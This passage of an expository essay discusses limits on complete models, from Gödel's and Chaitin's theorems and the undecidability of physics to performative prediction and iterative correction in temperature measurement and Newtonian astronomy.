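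Breuer's theorem does not support that step, because it concerns an observer who cannot tell which of several states a system is in, and this makes sense only if the system is in one of them. Rickles borrows an illustration from the physicist David Bohm, in which two cameras film a fish in a tank from different sides and viewers who see only the screens might think there were two fish. Rickles stresses that the comparison is imperfect, because he does not think the deeper reality has ready-made features like those of a fish. Without the assumption that reality lacks such features, however, the illustration supports the monist. The pictures differ because they show one fish in one place from different sides, and a viewer who worked this out could combine them into a better model.

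Rickles also asks whether people can know something if they can't know that they know it. A fallibilist will say that they can. If Rickles is right that they cannot, nobody could be sure of having the right model, but there might still be one.

### What Gödel, Tarski and Chaitin proved

A formal theory consists of a precise language, a set of axioms that a computer can list, and rules of proof that a computer can check. Logicians call such a theory complete if, for every sentence in its language, there is a proof either of the sentence or of its negation. The word means something different for a model, which is complete if it leaves out nothing about its target.

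Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent formal theory that includes enough arithmetic can prove or disprove every sentence in its language. He gave every sentence and every proof a number, so that claims about proofs became claims about whole numbers. He then built a sentence G that is true exactly when the theory contains no proof of G. If there were a proof of G, a computer could check it, and anyone could turn the check into a proof, within the theory, that G is provable. That would amount to a proof of not-G, so the theory would be inconsistent. A consistent theory therefore contains no proof of G, so G is true. To rule out a proof of not-G as well, logicians need to assume slightly more than consistency. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser found a different sentence that a theory can neither prove nor disprove as long as it is consistent.

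Gödel's second theorem is that such a theory contains a proof of its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the proof would not have reassured a doubter. In an inconsistent theory anyone can prove anything, including that the theory is consistent.

The Polish logician Alfred Tarski showed that truth for a formal language rich enough to express arithmetic cannot be defined within that language. If it could, the language would contain a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true. In a remark quoted by Svozil, Gödel gave this undefinability of truth as the real reason undecidable sentences exist. Provability can be defined within arithmetic but truth cannot, so the provable sentences and the true sentences cannot be exactly the same.

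Gregory Chaitin's theorem concerns Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. For every consistent theory of this kind there is a number L such that the theory contains no proof that any particular string has a K greater than L, even though all but finitely many strings do. The argument uses a program that goes through all the theory's proofs until it finds one showing that some particular string has a K of more than a million, and then prints that string. The program might take 10,000 bits, plus another 20 to write the number one million. If it found such a proof, a program of 10,020 bits would have printed a string that supposedly needs more than a million. So the theory, if it is consistent, contains no such proof.

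### From unprovable sentences to physics

The physicists Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, apply all three results to physics. They have in mind a theory of quantum gravity, which would unite quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory of gravity. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A theory of quantum gravity would be a consistent formal theory that includes arithmetic.
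2. By Gödel's theorem, it would leave some true sentences unprovable.
3. These sentences would correspond to physical facts.
4. So no theory that works purely by algorithms can account for everything in nature.
5. A computer simulation works purely by algorithms, so the universe is not a simulation.

In a companion essay, *Quantum gravity cannot be both consistent and complete*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) use the argument against physicist Steven Weinberg's idea of a final theory.

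The first step is reasonable, although not for the reason they give, which is that physicists need arithmetic to calculate. Tarski proved that the basic theory of the real numbers, with addition, multiplication and order, is complete, even though it allows a great deal of calculation. Gödel's theorem applies when a theory can also pick out the whole numbers. Physics can do this once it describes waves, because a sine wave crosses zero at evenly spaced points that we can count.

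The main problem is in step 3. Faizal and colleagues define the true sentences of their theory as those true of the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). They then describe the unprovable ones as physical facts, such as which microstate a black hole is in (its exact arrangement at the smallest scale), without justifying the move from numbers to physics. Mathematicians can rewrite a typical Gödel sentence as the claim that a certain equation has no solution in whole numbers. A theory of billiard balls that includes arithmetic will leave some such claims unsettled, but it may still determine where every ball will be at every moment.

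The microstate example is also a poor one because a particular black hole's microstate may depend on its past. Similarly, Newton's laws don't imply where Mars is today unless someone supplies its position at some other time, and that limit has nothing to do with Gödel's theorem.

Faizal and colleagues also rely on a mistaken version of Chaitin's theorem, in which no sentence above a certain complexity is provable. If we read a million coin tosses as a binary number n, the sentence "n = n" is about as complex as the tosses, but its proof takes one line. Chaitin's theorem instead rules out a proof that a particular string has no short description. A physicist could write down a very complicated microstate and prove things about it, but might never be able to prove that it had no shorter description.

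They have better evidence in a series of results about undecidable questions in physics. Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can decide, for every quantum system of a certain kind, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy and the next. A formal theory will therefore leave some physical questions open. If a theory contained a correct proof for every one of these systems, a computer could settle any case by searching through the proofs until it found the right one. So step 3 is true of some unprovable sentences. But the question about the gap concerns an idealised system of infinite size, and it is undecidable even though the physicist who asks it has already written down the exact rules that the system obeys.

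Redden (2025) makes the same point in *Provability vs. Execution*, replying to steps 4 and 5 with the example of John Conway's Game of Life. The game is a cellular automaton on a square grid where each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A cell with exactly three live neighbours is alive at the next step, a live cell with two live neighbours stays alive, and every other cell is dead. Like rule 110, the game is universal, so no algorithm can decide, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down, even though anyone can work out the next step by hand.

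Redden, who wrote the comment as a personal project, concludes that limits on what people can prove about a process do not prevent it from being run. Simulating the universe would be impossible if getting from one physical state to the next required answering an undecidable question, but nobody has found a physical process that requires this. None of this is evidence that the universe is a simulation.

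Faizal and colleagues could reply that a simulation would reproduce only the part of physics that algorithms can handle. They propose adding a "truth predicate" to the theory, defined as whatever certifies the true sentences that algorithms miss, and they suggest that it operates in nature. But they give no way to find out which sentences it certifies, and no experiment that would come out differently if it didn't exist. If they use it as a premise against simulation, they assume that nature contains something no computer can reproduce, which is what they set out to show.

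They also think, following the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, that people can grasp these extra truths by non-algorithmic understanding. Lucas and Penrose argued that human minds are not machines that follow a formal theory, because human mathematicians can see that G is true although the theory contains no proof of it. The argument is disputed. Mathematicians can show that G is true if the theory is consistent, but the theory itself normally contains a proof of that conditional statement. To conclude that G is true, they must also know that the theory is consistent, which may be easy for simple arithmetic but would be very hard for a theory complicated enough to describe everything a mathematician might come to believe. Rickles rejects Lucas's view for a different reason, which is that people cannot survey themselves as a whole either.

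No one needs non-algorithmic understanding to prove what a particular theory leaves open. Faizal and colleagues write that the consistency of a theory has to be established from outside, by a framework that is not algorithmic. They are right that the proof has to come from outside, but the outside framework can be another formal theory. For example, a computer can list the axioms of standard set theory, and mathematicians can use those axioms to define truth for arithmetic and prove that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent. Set theory has unprovable sentences of its own, which a stronger theory may settle, and so on without end. The later theories in this series prove more than the earlier ones and don't have to correct them.

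### Knowing the rules from the inside

Heylighen's principle of incomplete knowledge relied partly on a generalisation of Gödel's theorem, according to which no system can represent itself completely. For a system's rules, this is too strong. Svozil uses standard theorems about computation to show that any deterministic system capable of running every program can contain a complete description of itself. The worry about the picture on the wall suggests that the description would have to contain a description of itself, and so on for ever, but there is a way around this. Consider these instructions:

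Write out the following sentence, then write it again in quotation marks. "Write out the following sentence, then write it again in quotation marks."

Anyone who follows these instructions will produce an exact copy of both sentences. They write out the one quotation the instructions contain, and then they quote it. Programmers use the same trick to write programs that print their own code.

This is compatible with Breuer's theorem, because a program is different from a state. A computer can store its own program in a small part of its memory, and the program stays the same while the computer runs. The state is the contents of the whole memory, which keep changing, and the memory has no room for a second copy of everything it contains.

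Breuer's theorem implies that scientists living in a very large Game of Life, with brains made of patterns of cells, could never tell apart all the possible states of their world. Each of them would also be unable to answer one of Wolpert's questions correctly, and they would have no theory that determined, for every pattern, whether it eventually settles down. These are all limits on completeness. But the rule of their world needs only 18 bits, one for each combination of a cell's present state and its number of live neighbours, from none to eight. They could write down this rule exactly and would never have to revise it.

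Finding the rule is harder than storing it. Svozil notes that there is no general procedure for working out a system's rules from its behaviour. However long the scientists' records were, they would also fit a rule that gave the same results as theirs up to today and different results from tomorrow. The scientists might guess the right rule early and use it for ever without being able to prove it right.

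## Models that change what they describe

The rule of the Game of Life stays the same whatever its inhabitants believe about it. In human societies, however, people read forecasts about themselves and act on them, which changes the outcome and so whether the forecast was accurate.

A forecast can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating, and *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an example of each. If a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and fill it up.

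In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting is impossible, because any forecast published with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself. If he was right, modellers cannot produce even a correct public forecast of a single number, let alone a final model, because they are part of the world they model.

### Forecasts that come true after publication

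Two papers answered Morgenstern in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Herbert Simon studied election polls, which can draw voters towards the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or the one who is behind (an underdog effect).

Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast f of the percentage of the vote that a candidate will win. Let R(f) be the percentage the candidate wins once voters have seen f. The forecast comes true if R(f) = f. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved that there is at least one forecast that comes true if R stays within fixed bounds, here 0 and 100, and is continuous, which means roughly that its curve has no jumps.

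The proof can be shown on a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from 0 to 100. The outcome equals the forecast along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve for R starts on the left edge, which is on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, which is on or below it. If the curve can be drawn without lifting the pencil or leaving the square, it must touch the diagonal, and wherever it does, the forecast comes true. If the forecaster has to get several numbers right at once, such as the prices of many goods, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology.

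So a forecast can be exact even though it changes what it describes, and there may be more than one such forecast. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers. They withdraw their money if they expect a run and leave it in if they expect calm, so either forecast would come true if everyone believed it. Drivers who avoid roads they expect to be busy are hermits. Their curve slopes downwards, so it can cross the diagonal only once, and at most one forecast can be exact.

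A monist can accept that two forecasts about the bank would both come true and still say there is one correct account of the bank, the whole curve R, which implies both. But publishing the curve might change how depositors respond, so we can ask about the curve too whether some version of it would stay accurate once people had seen it.

The theorem doesn't show which forecast to publish. Palacio-Vera points out that a forecaster must know R to work this out in advance, including how much people will believe the forecast, and that a different degree of belief gives a different answer.

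### When no forecast comes true

The theorem gives no guarantee if the response jumps, and responses often jump when people act on a cutoff. For example, a school might give extra help to every pupil whose forecast chance of graduating is below 60%. Suppose one pupil has an 80% chance of graduating with help and a 50% chance without it. No forecast for this pupil can be correct, because any forecast below 60% brings help and makes the true chance 80%, while any forecast of 60% or more brings no help and makes it 50%. On the graph, the curve drops from above the diagonal to below it without touching it. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence of a jump like this among public school students in Wisconsin.

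Only downward jumps cause this trouble. If a curve jumps only upwards, some forecast still comes true, because the curve has to get back to the diagonal without jumping.

If a forecaster announces which of two doors Anna will use, and Anna sets out to falsify the forecast by always taking the other one, no announcement will come true. The forecaster is in much the same position as Wolpert's devices, which could not correctly answer a question about their own answer. Giving a probability instead doesn't help, since Anna can use the left door whenever its forecast chance is below 50% and the right door otherwise. Her actual chance of using the left door then drops from 100% to zero when the forecast reaches 50%.

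A crowd of contrarians can be easier to predict than Anna. Suppose each of a thousand people will stay away from a beach if the forecast attendance is above their personal limit, and these limits are spread evenly from 0 to 1,000. As the forecast rises, attendance falls by about one person at a time, so some forecast will be right to within a person or so. But if everyone's limit is 500, attendance drops from 1,000 to zero once the forecast passes 500, and every forecast is wrong by at least 500.

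Critics have questioned how often the 1954 result applies. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), citing Henshel (1995), reports the objection that continuous reactions are rare in social life. The beach example suggests that whether reactions are continuous depends on whether people share the same cutoff. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

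### Whether revision finds the right forecast

Suppose that a correct forecast exists but the forecaster doesn't know R, and simply publishes each outcome as the next forecast. For the video platform, let the number of viewers, in thousands, be

outcome = 10 + 0.5 × forecast.

For the road, let the number of cars, in thousands, be

outcome = 50 − 1.5 × forecast.

The correct forecast is 20 in both cases, since 10 + 10 = 20 and 50 − 30 = 20. The table shows the successive forecasts in each case, and those the traffic forecaster would make by moving only halfway from each forecast to the outcome.

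| Forecast | Video | Road | Road, moving halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Second | 10 | 18.5 | 19.75 |
| Third | 15 | 22.25 | 20.06 |
| Fourth | 17.5 | 16.63 | 19.98 |
| Fifth | 18.75 | 25.06 | 20.00 |

The video forecaster's error halves every time, so the forecasts settle at 20. The traffic forecaster starts with a much smaller error, but it grows by half every time and keeps changing sign. Since a road can't carry fewer than zero cars, the forecasts end up alternating between 0 and 50 forever.

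A correct forecast can therefore exist even if revision never finds it. Morgenstern was wrong to think that self-reference always rules out a correct forecast. But repeated revision doesn't necessarily bring a forecast closer to a correct one, even when every error is measured perfectly.

If the response is a straight line with slope s, each full correction multiplies the error by s, so the forecasts converge if s is between −1 and 1. A forecaster who moves only a fraction w of the way multiplies the error by 1 − w + ws instead. In the road example, where s is −1.5, moving halfway multiplies the error by −0.25, and moving 40% of the way multiplies it by zero, so the next forecast is exactly right.

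Revising a forecast in smaller steps doesn't help when the forecast is too strongly self-fulfilling. If outcome = 2 × forecast − 20, the correct forecast is again 20, but a forecast of 21 produces an outcome of 22. Moving the forecast halfway to the outcome gives 21.5, which is further from 20 than before, and even smaller steps only slow the drift.

### From one number to a whole model

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) extended this reasoning to statistical models with many parameters. One example is a bank's model of credit risk. If the model rates a customer as a high default risk, the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

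Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results once people have responded to the model. The loss is a penalty for inaccurate predictions. Retraining means finding the parameters with the lowest average loss on the data from D(θ), putting the new model into use, and repeating the process. A model is stable if retraining gives the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a single stable model if

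ε < γ/β.

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the parameters move a distance d, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε × d. The distance between two distributions is the least average distance that one would have to shift the probability to turn one into the other.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as the parameters move away from their best values.
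- β is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change by one unit.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For a forecast of a single number with squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is that the slope of the response must be less than 1 in size. The video forecasts meet this condition and the traffic forecasts don't. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any of their assumptions is dropped. For example, if outcome = 40 − forecast, the slope is −1, and retraining from a forecast of 21 gives 19, 21, 19 and so on.

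Slower revision can help with whole models too. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes methods that add a penalty to slow retraining. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that using data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge for a broader class of problems.

Where simple retraining doesn't work, the number of parameters matters a great deal. If the forecast is a single number and the outcome responds continuously to it, a forecaster can look for a correct forecast by repeatedly halving the range. If a forecast of 50 produces an outcome below 50, some correct forecast lies between 0 and 50, so the forecaster tries 25 next. Ten trials narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width. This method assumes that the same forecast always gets the same response, as Perdomo and colleagues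 also assume. That assumption may fail, because people who have seen nine bad forecasts may not believe the tenth.

No comparable shortcut exists for models with many parameters. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) showed that when εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding a stable model to a precision matching that excess can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game where no player gains by changing strategy alone. Most computer scientists think no fast general method exists for finding such an equilibrium. Anagnostides and colleagues also proved that any method that learns only from rounds of retraining can need exponentially many rounds. A stable model may therefore exist but be impractical to find.

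### Being right on average

Forecasters can avoid some of these difficulties if they don't insist on a single model. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below ½ and 0 otherwise. No forecast comes true, and retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0. But if the forecaster starts at 0 and then always publishes the average of all the outcomes so far, the next forecasts are 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and ³⁄₇, and they approach ½. About half the outcomes are 1, so the forecasts are right on average, although each misses by about a half.

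Farina and Perdomo proved a general version of this result. They consider learning methods that, in the long run, do about as well as the best single model chosen in hindsight. If a forecaster picks at random among the successive models such a method produces, the mixture is stable however people respond, meaning that no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that results from using the mixture.

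Choosing randomly between forecasts can also make them calibrated, so that, for example, events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that calibrated random forecasts always exist and can be found efficiently, even when a small change in the forecast causes a large change in the response. Suppose the school has many pupils like the one described earlier, and it gives a random third of them a forecast of 59.9% and the rest 60.1%. The first group then gets help and graduates at a rate of 80%, while the others graduate at 50%, so 60% graduate overall. The forecasts look accurate when rounded to whole percentages, but checking the two groups separately shows that both are badly wrong.

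An organisation has to deploy a model to learn how people respond to it, and a large platform might be able to do this only a few dozen times a year. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo reduced the required number of deployments to roughly d × log(1/δ), where d is the number of parameters and δ is the error the forecaster will tolerate. They also showed that averaging the parameters of the models in their mixture gives a single stable model if εβ/γ is at most 1. This works even when εβ/γ is exactly 1, where plain retraining can alternate for ever.

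### Stable models and best models

A stable model fits the data that results from its use better than any other model would fit that same data. The best model is the one with the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that would result from its own use. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that people who deploy models usually want the best one, but that a stable one is easier to find and check.

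Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose, for example, that the chance of heads is 60% plus a quarter of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is 63.3%, which makes the chance of heads 63.3% too. A forecast of 70% raises the chance only to 65%, so it is five points too high. But a forecaster who measures error by the average squared error does best with 70%, which scores 0.230 against 0.232 for the stable forecast, because the higher forecast makes the coin slightly more predictable.

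Perdomo and colleagues proved that the two kinds of model stay close when forecasts have little influence, but they can also be far apart. In an example from Perdomo, the true chance of an event is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. A random mix of forecasts just around 50% is calibrated, with an average squared error of about 0.25. A forecast of 0% is wrong by one point, but its average squared error is only 0.01. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods for finding stable models converge on the model with the highest loss.

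Low loss isn't always what people want from a forecast either. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues imagine a medical centre that gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients die sooner than they would have with treatment, and the model still predicts very well which patients will live longer.

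In other cases, a model loses accuracy because people used it successfully. If a model correctly identifies patients at high risk of a heart attack and doctors then prevent the heart attacks, the forecasts will look too pessimistic. If a forecaster treated this as an error and retrained the model on the new data, it would score the same patients as low-risk, and doctors who trusted the new scores might stop treating them.

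## How a wrong model is corrected step by step

Astronomers can revise their models more easily than traffic forecasters can, because a forecast can change how people drive but not how a planet moves. If an astronomer's prediction turns out wrong, the fault lies in the model, the measurements or the arithmetic, and the astronomer can observe the planet again to test a correction. But the astronomer can find the fault only by using other models and instruments, which may also be faulty.

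### The cycle of revision

Box described scientific work as a cycle. Investigators propose a tentative model, deduce what they should observe if it is right, and compare this with what they do observe. They then look for patterns in the differences, which statisticians call residuals, and revise the model.

Suppose the owner of an ice-cream kiosk expects to sell ten cones for every degree above 10°C, or 150 cones on a 25°C day. After a month, the owner finds that the weekday forecasts were roughly right but that weekend sales were about 60 cones higher than forecast. Changing the number of cones per degree won't fix this, because the model ignores the day of the week. This is a structural error, meaning an error in the form of the model's equations. Once the owner adds 60 cones for weekends, a smaller pattern that the weekend rush had hidden may show up, such as lower sales on windy days.

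Box (1982), in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, argued that this cycle needs two kinds of inference. Estimation assumes the model has the right form and uses data to set its numbers. Criticism checks whether the data are believable if the model is right. In one of Box's examples, an investigator expects about 20% of trials to succeed, with roughly the confidence that four successes in twenty earlier trials would justify, and then runs ten more. If three succeed, the result is unsurprising, since the model gave it a 17% chance. If eight succeed, estimation combines the old and new results and returns a success rate of 40%, without revealing any problem. Criticism shows that the model gave eight or more successes a chance of only about 1 in 760, so one of its assumptions is probably wrong, perhaps the assumption that the new trials are like the old ones.

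Criticism of a model can also mislead, because people can see some pattern in almost any set of data. A kiosk owner who checks enough possibilities may find that sales were unusually high on dates that are prime numbers. Box therefore wanted significance tests, which measure how often a pattern as strong as the one observed would arise by chance.

Investigators also have to decide which errors to correct. In *Science and Statistics*, Box advised them to focus on the important ones, and not to worry about mice when there are tigers about. He also warned against elaborating a model for its own sake. A kiosk model with a separate correction for each of the past thirty days would fit the month perfectly but would not help forecast tomorrow. In a 1979 paper, Box gave the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, as an example of a false but useful model. No real gas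 obeys it exactly, but it is accurate enough for many purposes.

The cycle has no natural end. Box, in *Statistics for Discovery*, says that in practice investigators stop when their knowledge is satisfactory for the time being, for example when a company is far enough ahead of its competitors. They may also change their aims. An industrial team Box describes looked for a higher yield and didn't find one, but discovered how to get the same yield in half the time, which made a planned extension of the plant unnecessary. Elliott (2012), in *Epistemic and Methodological Iteration in Scientific Research*, distinguishes revising claims from moving back and forth between research methods, and argues that moving between methods can lead researchers to revise their claims.

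### Measuring temperature without a thermometer

The cycle depends on observations that investigators can trust, and early researchers on heat had no reliable thermometer. To check whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, they would have needed to plot its volume against its temperature, which requires a reliable thermometer. They might have predicted how mercury expands from a good theory of heat, but nobody could test such a theory without measuring temperatures.

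Hasok Chang, a philosopher and historian of science at Cambridge, describes getting stuck on this circle in The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*. He concluded that investigators escaped it by adopting a standard they knew was doubtful, using it to learn something about heat, and then correcting the standard with what they had learned. Chang calls this epistemic iteration.

The earliest standard for temperature was the feeling of hot and cold. People noticed that liquid in a glass tube rose when they felt warmer, so they made thermoscopes, which are tubes that show changes in temperature but have no numbers. Then they found cases where the two standards disagreed. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in a lukewarm bucket, the water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermoscope gives a single reading. Investigators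 trusted the thermoscope over their sensations because it was more consistent, although they had originally trusted it because it agreed with those sensations. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, gives the further example of caves, which feel colder in summer than in winter but are actually warmer.

Chang calls the rule behind such decisions the principle of respect. A new standard has to agree with the old one in most cases but can correct it in others. For example, the standard before the thermoscope was how hot or cold things felt, so nobody would have adopted a thermoscope whose reading fell whenever people felt hot.

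Makers needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature, to put numbers on the tube. The astronomer Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that every workman used his own standard. NYU lecture slides on Chang's 2004 book *Inventing Temperature* list early candidates including melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory, and the hottest water a person could bear to keep a hand in.

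Boiling water was a better candidate, but its temperature was less constant than it seemed. By 1776, when the Royal Society of London set up a committee on the problem, even the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water, according to Granados Mateo in *How scientists made temperature measurable*. Air pressure caused some of the variation. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, suspected that dissolved air mattered too, and spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove it. The water then reached 112.2°C before boiling explosively.

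The temperature of steam turned out to be steadier than that of boiling water. In 1842, François Marcet found that water boiling at over 105°C gave off steam only a few tenths of a degree above 100°C. But around 1880, John Aitken showed that without dust in the air, steam can cool below its usual condensing temperature and remain steam. The steam point had seemed fixed because ordinary air happens to be dusty and nobody had thought to filter it.

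A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer calibrated to match at the fixed points of 0°C and 100°C can still give different readings near 50°C. In the 1840s, the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault began testing whether thermometers of the same kind agreed with one another, instead of trying to establish which liquid or gas expands evenly. At high temperatures, mercury thermometers made from different types of glass differed by more than 5°C, while air thermometers containing air at different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of one another. Regnault reasoned that one thing cannot have two temperatures at once, so he preferred the air thermometer for its consistency. His test could rule out bad instruments, but it couldn't show that a good one was right, because instruments that agree can all share the same error.

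Agreement between instruments is better evidence when they work in different ways, because they are less likely to all err by the same amount. Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, an electrical thermometer and several alcohol thermometers, and all gave about −40°C. Sometimes investigators had little besides agreement to rely on. The potter Josiah Wedgwood estimated the heat of furnaces from how much pieces of clay shrank, while his critics preferred other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. Chang, quoted in the NYU slides, judged that each of the critics' methods was as poorly founded as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other.

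### Kelvin's absolute scale

Regnault's scale still depended on the behaviour of air. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a scale that did not depend on any substance, and in 1848 he proposed one based on Sadi Carnot's theory of a perfect heat engine. Carnot had assumed that an engine gives out as much heat as it takes in. After James Joule convinced Thomson that engines turn some of the heat into work, Thomson revised the definition. In the version of 1854, a perfectly reversible engine takes in heat Q₁ at temperature T₁ and gives out heat Q₂ at temperature T₂, and

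T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂.

If the engine takes in 400 units of heat and gives out 300, the hotter temperature is four-thirds of the colder one.

Nobody can build a perfectly reversible engine. A thermometer filled with an ideal gas would show the same temperatures, but no real gas is ideal. Joule and Thomson therefore forced real gases through a narrow opening and used the change in temperature to estimate how far each gas departed from the ideal. In 1887, Hugh Callendar and Henri Louis Le Chatelier turned such results into a procedure for correcting an air thermometer. They wrote the gas law as

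pv = (1 − φ)RT,

where p is pressure, v is volume, R is a constant, T is absolute temperature and φ is the small departure from the ideal. The experiments gave

φ = 0.001173 × (p/p₀) × (T₀/T)³,

where p₀ is standard pressure and T₀ is the absolute temperature of melting ice.

One needs T to find φ and φ to find T, so the calculation starts with a slightly wrong T. Suppose that, at standard pressure, the ideal gas law gives an oven's temperature as 400 degrees above absolute zero. Using 400 for T gives a φ of about 0.00037, which raises the temperature to 400.15. Repeating the calculation with 400.15 changes the answer by less than 0.0002 of a degree.

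The corrections shrink quickly here because φ is tiny and hardly depends on small changes in T. In other cases they can grow, as they did in the traffic forecasts that swung ever more widely. The NYU slides point out that investigators have to check that the corrections get smaller for each gas, and that thermometers with different gases approach the same scale. The formula for φ is also open to correction, because it came from experiments with ordinary thermometers.

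According to the NYU slides, Chang counts a new stage in such a history as progress if it improves on the old one in some recognised virtue, such as accuracy, consistency or scope. He thinks progress cannot mean getting closer to the truth, because nobody could check whether that was happening. Adding numbers to a thermoscope enriched an existing standard without contradicting it. Trusting the thermoscope over the hand when they disagreed was self-correction, which Chang compares to seeing the scratches on his glasses while looking through them. Isaac replies that measurements by independent methods would not converge so precisely unless they had picked out something stable in the world. Both agree that investigators never had a starting point beyond doubt. Chang adds that iteration can reach a dead end, and gives alchemy as an example.

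### Seven ways to find a planet

The history of gravity research is a longer and more exacting test of repeated correction. *Closing the Loop*, by the philosopher of science George Smith, begins this history around 1680, when Isaac Newton knew of seven ways to calculate a planet's position. All seven gave the planet an elliptical orbit but differed in how they placed it on the ellipse at a given time. Johannes Kepler and Jeremiah Horrocks used the area rule, by which a line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Ismaël Boulliau, Thomas Streete and Nicholas Mercator used geometrical constructions. Vincent Wing first measured the planet's motion from a point that swung back and forth inside the ellipse, and later switched to a construction of his own.

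All seven methods were accurate to within about five arcminutes, which is about a sixth of the Moon's apparent width. Comparing their predictions with the sky therefore could not show which method, if any, was right.

Newton realized that no planet ever follows the same path twice, because every planet pulls on the Sun and on every other planet. He thought that calculating all these motions exactly was probably beyond any human mind. So he accepted, for the solar system, much the same premise about complexity as people who argue for endless revision. Even so, he proposed that all bodies attract each other with a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and he recommended treating such a law as exact, or very nearly so, until observations showed otherwise.

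Smith thinks this was a deliberate strategy for learning from complicated motions. If the law is exact, one can deduce what would happen in simpler circumstances. A planet subject only to the Sun's pull would follow the area rule exactly and repeat the same ellipse forever. The law gives no circumstances in which any of the rival constructions would hold exactly, so it singles out the area rule even though all seven methods fit the observations about equally well. Treating the law as exact also makes errors more informative. A persistent mismatch with the calculated orbit must come from something left out of the calculation, unless the law is wrong, whereas a mismatch with a curve merely fitted to the planet's positions may show only that it was the wrong sort of curve.

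In this case, treating a law as exact made the models built on it easier to revise. If Newton had regarded the law as only roughly right, he could have put any small error down to the roughness, and he wouldn't have learned as much. This counts against the argument for endless revision, which assumes that pursuing a final model gets in the way of making good revisable ones. But Newton held the law provisionally, so people who favour endless revision can claim him as well.

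### Finding what the calculation left out

Astronomers who followed Newton went round a loop:

1. They calculated an orbit from the law and from all the influences they knew about.
2. They compared it with observations and looked for a discrepancy with a clear pattern.
3. They looked for a physical source of the discrepancy.
4. They checked whether that source had other effects that they could observe.
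5. They added the source to the calculation and started again, usually with a smaller discrepancy.

According to Smith, the real test of Newton's theory was whether astronomers could complete this loop. They almost always knew of some discrepancy, and the only long period without one lasted about three decades from 1788. A discrepancy would therefore have counted against the theory only if it lasted and nobody could find its source.

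The fourth step prevents astronomers from inventing whatever source they need. Newton could account for only half the speed at which the Moon's orbit turns. He seems to have wondered whether the Earth's magnetism caused the rest, but he didn't calculate the strength of the magnetic force from the missing half. A force calculated that way would have fit whether or not it existed, so the fit would have been no evidence for it. The French mathematician Alexis-Claude Clairaut ran into the same discrepancy in the 1740s and proposed adding a term to the law of gravity. In 1749, he carried the calculation further and found that the original law gave the right answer.

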